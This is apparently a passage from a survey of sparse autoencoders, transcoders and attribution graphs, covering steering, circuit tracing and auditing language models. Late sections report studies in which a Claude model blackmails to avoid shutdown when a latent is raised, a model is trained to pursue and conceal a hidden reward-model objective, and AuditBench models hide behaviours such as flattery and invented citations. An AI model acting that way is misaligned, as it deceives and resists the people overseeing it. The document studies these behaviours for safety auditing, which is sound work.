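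Few latents scored high on both measures. High input scores were most common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. A layer 8 latent of Gemma 2 2B for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When the researchers raised it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they raised it moderately, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

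The researchers then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with a high output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, original AxBench result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
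| Prompting, original AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly right relative to the original AxBench scores. Relative to their own unselected latents, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. About three-quarters of the total improvement at layer 31 came before selection, which they suggest could be due to their different sample of instructions or an unstable language model judge. Selection also drops concepts whose latents score badly, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. It identifies concepts that an SAE can steer toward, but does not find better latents for the others.

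In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead replaced the automatic labels with the tags that users gave their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball", then steered Gemma 2 9B with the best matches. On several forums the latents did about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but they did worse than prompting. Selecting latents by output score as well helped only a little, so accurate labels seem to have mattered more. Like Arad and colleagues, they tested only concepts for which the SAE had a suitable latent. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting hard to match because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They call steering with latents "controlled" damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

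Combining many latents can also help. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) built steering vectors from the latents that differed most between wanted and unwanted responses. On Llama 2 7B, one such vector changed the sentiment of the output in 59.7% of cases, compared with 45.0% for a plain difference between average activations, though the text was less fluent. On Gemma 2 2B the advantage was smaller, and the plain difference did slightly better on one of the three tasks. Because feature splitting can scatter a concept over several latents, they also added latents that their ranking had missed but whose decoder directions were similar to those of the selected latents. This raised the sentiment result on Llama to 62.7%. Such vectors can contain hundreds of latents, so they lose much of the interpretability that made a single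 latent attractive.

### Similar latents with different effects

Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran into the selection problem in a public product. In September 2024 it released an interface that let users chat with Llama 3 8B and raise or lower its latents, using the error-preserving edit. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that some latents steered reliably while very similar-looking ones had little or no effect. Raising one latent was usually enough to encourage a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required lowering several. A notice from February 2026 states, without giving a reason, that Goodfire has deprecated the demonstration interface and its API, which let other programs use it.

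In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that a latent's connections to later latents help predict whether steering with it will change the model's output. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the model's MLP layers. When they asked a model the colour of grass, two latents for "green" were active on the same token. Both latents activated on similar text and promoted similar tokens, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red" and suppressing the other had no effect. The effective latent fed into later latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other fed into latents for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web pages.

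The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored each ranking by the correct latent's place, from 0 for first to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5. With only the activating text, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.446 when the promoted tokens were added, 0.381 when the downstream latents were added instead, and 0.355 with both. In a group of five, 0.355 means an average place of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. The researchers call the improvement modest and present the work as preliminary.

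They also applied the method to a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses to do so. Only one of several latents related to desperation had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Raising that latent made the model blackmail, while raising the others did not.

### Controlling the output language

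*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the target language and how relevant it is to the question. The results below are averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means on the residual stream | 84.5 |
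| Editing language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Prompting, with the instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Linear probe's direction | 48.6 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE latents | 42.3 |

The SAE version failed mainly at changing the language. Its answers were in the target language 29.5% of the time, against 83.5% for the residual-stream version. The SAE version scored 85.4 for Chinese but 11.3 for Vietnamese. Prompting's lower score on this model did not carry over to Aya Expanse 8B, which its developers built for multilingual use. There, prompting scored 90.2 and difference-in-means scored 83.1. No public SAE was available for that model.

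The 42.2-point gap reflects more than the quality of the SAE. The researchers chose the best settings for each method separately, so the residual-stream version steered at layer 20 and the SAE version at layer 25. The SAE version also had fewer layers to choose from, because public SAEs existed for only five. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that the reported strength is 5 in one place and 15 in another. Even at equal strengths, the two methods could change the activations by different amounts, because the SAE version fixes the size of the change before decoding it.

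The SAE version keeps the reconstruction error, so damage from replacing the activation cannot explain its low score. But the error can still affect the steering direction. Every activation is x = W_dec z + b_dec + e, where e is the reconstruction error. Writing Δ for the difference between the averages in two languages,

Δx = W_dec Δz + Δe

The residual-stream method steers along Δx, while the SAE method steers along W_dec Δz. At the same layer and on the same text, the two directions would differ by exactly Δe, the difference in reconstruction error. If the SAE reconstructs a language badly, its steering direction misses some of what distinguishes that language. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that the SAEs' training text may have covered some languages poorly, which would fit this explanation, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

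### Steering as evidence about meaning

Successful steering shows that adding a direction at a particular layer and strength makes the model more likely to express a concept. This is useful evidence for a latent's label, because the text that activates the latent can reflect a quirk of the dataset the researcher searched. However, steering tests only the latent's effect on the output, not what activates it. The "hair" latent steered well, although none of the tokens that activated it most were among those it promoted.

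The effect may also come partly from other latents. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to push each latent to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents with many others close to them in decoder direction generally needed a smaller push. The rank correlation was −0.546 in the clearest case, on Gemma 2 9B, but much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that pushing one latent also pushes its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 5 along the other. A rise in refusals could then reflect a whole group of latents, which would make it weak evidence for the label of any one of them.

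Steering can work through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues, following an argument by Makelov and others, illustrate this with an activation of three numbers. The activation is (2, 0, 1) for input A and (0, 0, 0) for input B. The rest of the model ignores the first number and adds the other two, so the output is 1 for A and 0 for B. The third number causes this difference, since the second is zero for both inputs. If a researcher copies the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from A's activation into B's, B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as for A. The edit moved information from a number the model ignores into one that is normally inactive, and left the third number unchanged. Checking a proposed mechanism therefore requires interventions on its intermediate steps as well as on the final output.

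A failure to steer is equally easy to misread. Suppressing Anthropic's hexadecimal "green" latent did not change the model's answer about grass, but the latent's downstream connections suggested that it should affect the answer to a different question. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the same latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

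## Tracing a model's computation with attribution graphs

Steering tests how a latent affects the output but reveals little about the steps in between, such as those that distinguish Anthropic's two "green" latents. Tracing methods map these steps from the input tokens through intermediate latents to the output. A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour.

### Sparse feature circuits

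In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced circuits made of SAE latents in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. They also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which held 1 to 15% of the variance, in the circuits as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.

To find the latents that help the model choose a verb, they paired inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured m = log P("are") − log P("is"). A latent's effect is the change in m on "The teacher" when the latent takes the strength it has on "The teachers". Testing every latent this way would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effect from the gradient of m with respect to the latent's strength a:

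effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a on "The teachers" − a on "The teacher")

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every latent at once. The estimate was too low for some nodes in the earliest layers, so the researchers used gradients from ten points between the two strengths. They then kept the latents and connections whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold.

Marks and colleagues tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. Circuits made of latents and error nodes preserved most of the performance with fewer than 100 nodes, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. They acknowledge that this comparison overstates the advantage of latents, because one error node can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely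 disrupted the model.

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier, a method they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned mostly gender. A person then examined the latents in its circuit and switched off those irrelevant to profession. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time.

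| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Editing neurons instead of latents raised profession accuracy only to 75.5%. SHIFT needed no examples that separated gender from profession, and nobody had to name the unwanted cue in advance. An ordinary probe trained on the same data cannot separate the two. SHIFT is a practical success for readable latents, although the test involved one small model and a cue that a person could easily recognise as irrelevant.

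### Why tracing moved to transcoders

The connections in a sparse feature circuit hold only for the inputs used to estimate them, because an MLP often lies between two latents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that an SAE latent is usually a combination of many neurons. To follow its effect through an MLP, a researcher has to follow all those neurons, and each one's response depends on the rest of the input.

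A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input through a wide, sparse layer of latents. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes what the model represents at one point.

Suppose a transcoder latent s has strength a_s and decoder direction d_s, and a latent t in a later layer has encoder direction e_t. Latent s adds a_s·d_s to the residual stream, which changes t's pre-activation by a_s(d_s · e_t). The product d_s · e_t depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same on every prompt.

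### The cross-layer transcoder

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method that most later work follows. They had found that models often strengthen the same concept in layer after layer. For example, when they used one transcoder per layer, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen latents.

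Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent such a chain with latents in a single layer. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents there are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the prediction of that layer's MLP output y^ℓ adds up contributions from all layers so far:

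ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

Here W_dec,i^ℓ is the concatenation of latent i's decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty for a very strong latent is only slightly larger than for a fairly strong one. This makes the total penalty closer to a count of active latents than an L1 penalty is.

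Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The largest CLT for the research model averaged 88 active latents per token and had an error of about 11.5%, while the largest for Haiku averaged 235 and had an error of about 21.7%. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

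### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions. Even so, errors build up from layer to layer, and a replacement whose top prediction differs half the time is a poor guide to the original.

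The researchers therefore build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the divisors the model uses to normalise activations. At every layer and token, they also add an error node that restores the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction.

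The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. It was constructed to do so, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

With everything else fixed, the latents' own thresholds are the only nonlinear part left. The effect of latent s on the reading of a later latent t is then a single number, which becomes an edge in the graph:

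A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) is the sum over all linear routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the fixed attention patterns. Suppose s has strength 3 and writes to layers 4 and 5, t reads the residual stream at layer 6, and no attention is involved. If the directions s writes have dot products of 0.2 and 0.1 with t's encoder direction, then w(s→t) is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the edge is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. If the only other contributions are −0.3 from another latent and 0.4 from an error node, t's reading is exactly 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0.

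An attribution graph consists of these edges and four kinds of node: the input tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same node. If S is the matrix of these shares, then S² adds up the two-step paths, S³ the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

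B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so a person labels the latents and groups those that play the same role into "supernodes". When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers grouped the three latents into one supernode.

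### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have first identified the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

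In the graph, latents for Dallas fed into latents for Texas, which fed into latents that make the model say "Austin". Latents for the word "capital" fed into latents that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also fed into the "Austin" group. The graph also had direct positive connections from Dallas to Austin.

These connections belong to the replacement model, so the researchers tested them in Claude itself. They pushed each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal strength and recorded what changed:

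- Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "Austin" groups but hardly affected the group for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the groups for saying a capital and for saying "Austin", but left Texas largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the group for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

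They then swapped the intermediate state, Texas, for California. They used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find a group of latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, but some places that are not US states required a stronger intervention.

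Swapping the state is good evidence that the model looks up a capital from a representation of the state. If the answer had depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have produced the matching capital. The graph also gives a testable account of which latents influence which others, which Templeton and colleagues' test on the Kobe Bryant prompt did not. However, the swap does not show how much the direct route from Dallas contributes, and the edits pushed latents outside their usual range.

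Other graphs showed steps that are less obvious from the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku had active latents for "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

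### How much of the computation a graph captures

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how far error nodes limit a graph. "Completeness" is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents and tokens rather than from error nodes. The "replacement score" is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced from the input tokens to the output.

Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from latents or tokens and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.80 however deep the graph is. The replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 if each path has two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 if it has four, because some influence is lost at every step. This helps explain the scores for one example graph from the 18-layer model:

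| Transcoders, 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Pruning lowers completeness further. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes that the default setting keeps.

To check whether the graphs predict what happens in the original model, the researchers switched off every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. They also applied the same change to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

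Some of the agreement between the graph and the intervention results is built into the method. The researchers held the MLP outputs at their edited values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally after it. The direct effects up to that layer therefore had to match the graph, and only the later, indirect effects and the final output could differ from it. They also usually tried several cut-off layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the interventions test the direction of an effect better than its size.

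Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. In one failure, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters and misspellings. Claude refused, but the graph could not show what had led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Error nodes represent the part of the model's activity that the learned features don't capture, a gap that also limits SAEs.

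### Explaining attention

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to a particular token, which is sometimes the main question. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" but doesn't show why B is correct. Ameisen and colleagues described their graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases.

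In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, scores each pair of tokens as

score = x_q · W_QK x_k

where x_q is the activation at the token that is looking, x_k is the activation at the token it might attend to, and W_QK is a fixed matrix. If SAEs write the two activations as sums of directions v_i with strengths a_i and u_j with strengths b_j, the score becomes a sum of terms a_i b_j (v_i · W_QK u_j), plus terms for biases and errors. Each term shows how much one pair of latents raises or lowers the score.

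For the "Aunt" prompt, the relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents on "Sally" only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with active "correct answer" latents. Error nodes still hid most of the computation that identified 1945 as correct.

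When the model was asked whether bananas are yellow, some attention heads responded when the colour and the object matched, and others when they did not. Changing "yellow" latents to "red" ones in the heads' input turned the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

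This extension has drawbacks. The number of possible routes between two latents through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream of every layer, which limit each edge to one attention step. This makes the connections through MLPs nonlinear again, a problem that transcoders had solved. The method also explains the score for each token separately, although tokens compete for a head's attention.

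*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which attention heads compare tokens into a few interpretable parts and attributes attention scores to those parts.

### Steps that a transcoder can skip

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can predict every MLP output correctly and still misrepresent how the model computed it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a small network whose computation is known. The network determines whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but had no active latents in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table that mapped the four inputs directly to the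 answer.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of all the vectors a latent writes, joined into one long vector. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a total length of √4 = 2, while four separate latents that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have lengths that add up to 4. The penalty for the shortcut is therefore half as large before the tanh function is applied.

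It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models. In one test, Gemma 2 2B completed a list of verbs from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". Per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these latents changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT had no such latents, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. It is unknown which account is correct, so the per-layer account could be the misleading one.

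Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the problem. In the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, latents for the city and for Denmark strengthened each other in turn, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. They respond that graphs only provide hypotheses, which researchers must test in the original model. Researchers can test steps that appear in a graph. The Dallas graph, for example, contained Texas, and replacing Texas with California changed the answer. But a missing step leaves nothing in the graph to test, so a short path in a cross-layer graph is weak evidence that the model took a short path.

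### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph records how a model handled one prompt. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared these graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Attribution graphs can lose the geometry of a model's representations, as in the case of addition. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of latents for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum, and combined them to get 95. Suppressing the latents for the 6 changed the answer to 98, with the first digit still correct. Other researchers studied number representations across many examples and found that models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The graphs instead contain separate latents for particular combinations of digits. Transcoder training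 preserves information but not geometry, so it can break a smooth structure into pieces.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for more general rules in the weights between latents, which are the same on every prompt. Among latents active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense. Across the whole dictionary, many of the strongest weights had no effect because they linked latents that are never active together. Weighting connections by how often both latents are active removes many of these, but it also hides cases where one latent prevents another from activating.

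Feature splitting adds to the problem because two graphs can show the same mechanism with different latents. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Many latents seemed to mean "say 'during'", but none was active on all twelve prompts.

A single graph also leaves out inactive latents, which can be important. Claude has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar people switch them off. The researchers found this only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

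### Groups chosen by hand

In the diagrams that most readers see, a person has chosen how to label and group the latents. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group latents automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They did not measure the quality of their own groups and left readers to judge it. Their labels were sometimes wrong even for addition, where they could check each latent against every possible sum. For example, using text examples alone, they had labeled a latent as representing any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

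In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers fixed the labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a group to fit a result. A different person might still have drawn a different diagram. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a system that forms the groups automatically. To test a group, the system also intervenes on a random set of latents from outside all the groups, with the same number from each layer. If the labelled group has a much larger effect, the concept its members share probably matters. This control would also help check groups made by hand.

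### Replications and newer tools

Outside researchers could not inspect Claude, so they needed to test the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library in May, with an interactive version on Neuronpedia. By August, users had made more than 7,000 graphs there. EleutherAI, a research organisation, released its own library, and Goodfire built another for internal use.

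The group from five organisations, including Anthropic, reported that these tools had reproduced many of the original findings. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the much weaker Gemma 2 2B went from Dallas to Texas to Austin and also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin. In a small Llama model, researchers found latents that track where a clause ends. Changing them altered how the model continued ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file".

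Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. It found several rough rules. One latent, for example, promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire's account differed from an earlier analysis of the same behaviour, partly because many latents respond only to a narrow range of years. Tools that agree on the simplest examples may therefore still explain a mechanism differently.

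The group also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically better. Training the transcoders further to match the model's output brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but did not improve the replacement score.

Work in 2026 has made the method easier to use and extended it to other kinds of model, but several original limits remain. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training CLTs, still holds attention fixed, and its developers got unstable results when they trained directly for a higher replacement score. Neuronpedia now hosts Google DeepMind's transcoders for the Gemma 3 models and a Fudan University team's tracing method with interpretable attention. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces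 the state-capital task through a model's own neurons, without training a replacement model.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier worked almost normally when either cross-layer or per-layer transcoders replaced only its late layers, but got worse when they replaced all its layers. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to FLUX.1, a model that generates images.

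### A graph as evidence

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues rank kinds of evidence that a latent plays a role in a mechanism. Finding only that latents are active together is weak evidence. A targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires changing the meaning in a controlled way, ruling out damage from reconstruction error, and testing other possible pathways.

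An attribution graph that hasn't been tested with interventions is a hypothesis about the original model, and Lindsey and colleagues present their graphs that way. It is more specific than a list of active latents because it predicts which later latents should change and which should not. Replacing Texas with California met part of the stronger standard, since it changed the meaning of one step and produced the matching answer. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is an alternative pathway that still needs testing.

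A failed intervention does not always refute a graph. If two routes lead to the same answer, suppressing one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses both. Kamath and colleagues saw a similar effect when they suppressed attention heads and later heads compensated.

A graph is much weaker evidence that a model did not take a step than that it did. The step could be in an error node, in the attention patterns or in a layer that the transcoder skipped. This matters for safety audits, where the aim may be to show that a model has no hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues think graphs could help find such problems, but warn that finding nothing should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

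## Auditing models and discovering unknown concepts

An attribution graph explains a response that a researcher has already chosen, whereas an auditor searches a model for a hidden goal or bad habit that they suspect but cannot yet name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to this kind of search than to the detection and steering tasks on which they did badly.

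### Naming the concept first or last

Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks that start with a named concept, such as detecting basketball players or steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge, from tasks that produce a concept as the answer, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. They call a concept of the second kind unknown even if it is familiar in itself. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks.

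This distinction fits the probing results. Linear probes usually did better when researchers supplied the concept and its labels, but researchers can't use a probe to find out which concept to label. An SAE provides thousands of candidates, which they can rank by how well each predicts something of interest, such as clicks or a model's bad answers.

Mistakes also do less harm in discovery. A latent that fails to activate on a third of the texts about its concept is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the concept to a researcher, who can then label the texts directly and test the idea without the latent. This check catches false discoveries, but it does not reveal concepts that the dictionary lacks.

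Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after the main results had come in, so those results illustrate it but don't test it. The evidence on the two sides is also unequal. The probing and steering studies compared SAEs directly with other methods, but one of the two main positive examples, the study of planned rhymes and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't test another method on the same prompts.

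A proper test of discovery would confirm each concept on data not used to find it. If a researcher checks 10,000 irrelevant latents at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will appear significant by chance. The test would also run a simpler method on the same data and question. Lamsiyah and colleagues apply a similar standard to prediction in general. They treat a correlation on the training data as weak evidence, and outperforming a relevant baseline on new data as moderate evidence.

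### An auditing game with a planted objective

In early 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

The model's training had two stages, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same objective. In the first stage, researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as liking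 chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The model's hidden objective was therefore to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. To win, a team had to find this objective, which explained the model's separate habits, and not just notice one habit, such as the chocolate.

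Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. The successful teams used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The game shows that access helped, but with only four teams and several tools in use, it can't show how much the SAEs contributed.

SAE latents could lead an auditor to the answer fairly directly. In the trained model, latents related to reward-model bias were often active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, before the model had written anything. An auditor who looked up the training text that activated such a latent would find the documents about the Oxford paper.

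This route depends on the SAE's training data. In a follow-up that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise, Bricken and others replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training text did not include the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have served mainly as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text, and that it may miss a concept that is rare in its own training text. Someone who has the training data can search it directly, so the SAE was probably convenient in this game but not necessary.

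### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A test with one planted objective gives limited evidence about how well a tool works. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it (example conversations or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

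An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any were right. The researchers ran each combination of tool and model 16 times.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
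| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another tool has it write what the user might say next, and prefilling supplies the first words of its reply. These tools helped the agent when a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers together, but not when the agent wrote its own prompts.

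SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool ran the target model on 50 general questions and used Goodfire's public dictionary to collect the 50 strongest layer-50 latents at each token. A language model then discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. This design could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances, because the general questions might never activate the relevant latents.

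However, the general questions can't be the whole explanation. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also worked from 50 general questions. Agents with this tool did better than agents with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, although the oracles read layer 40 instead of layer 50.

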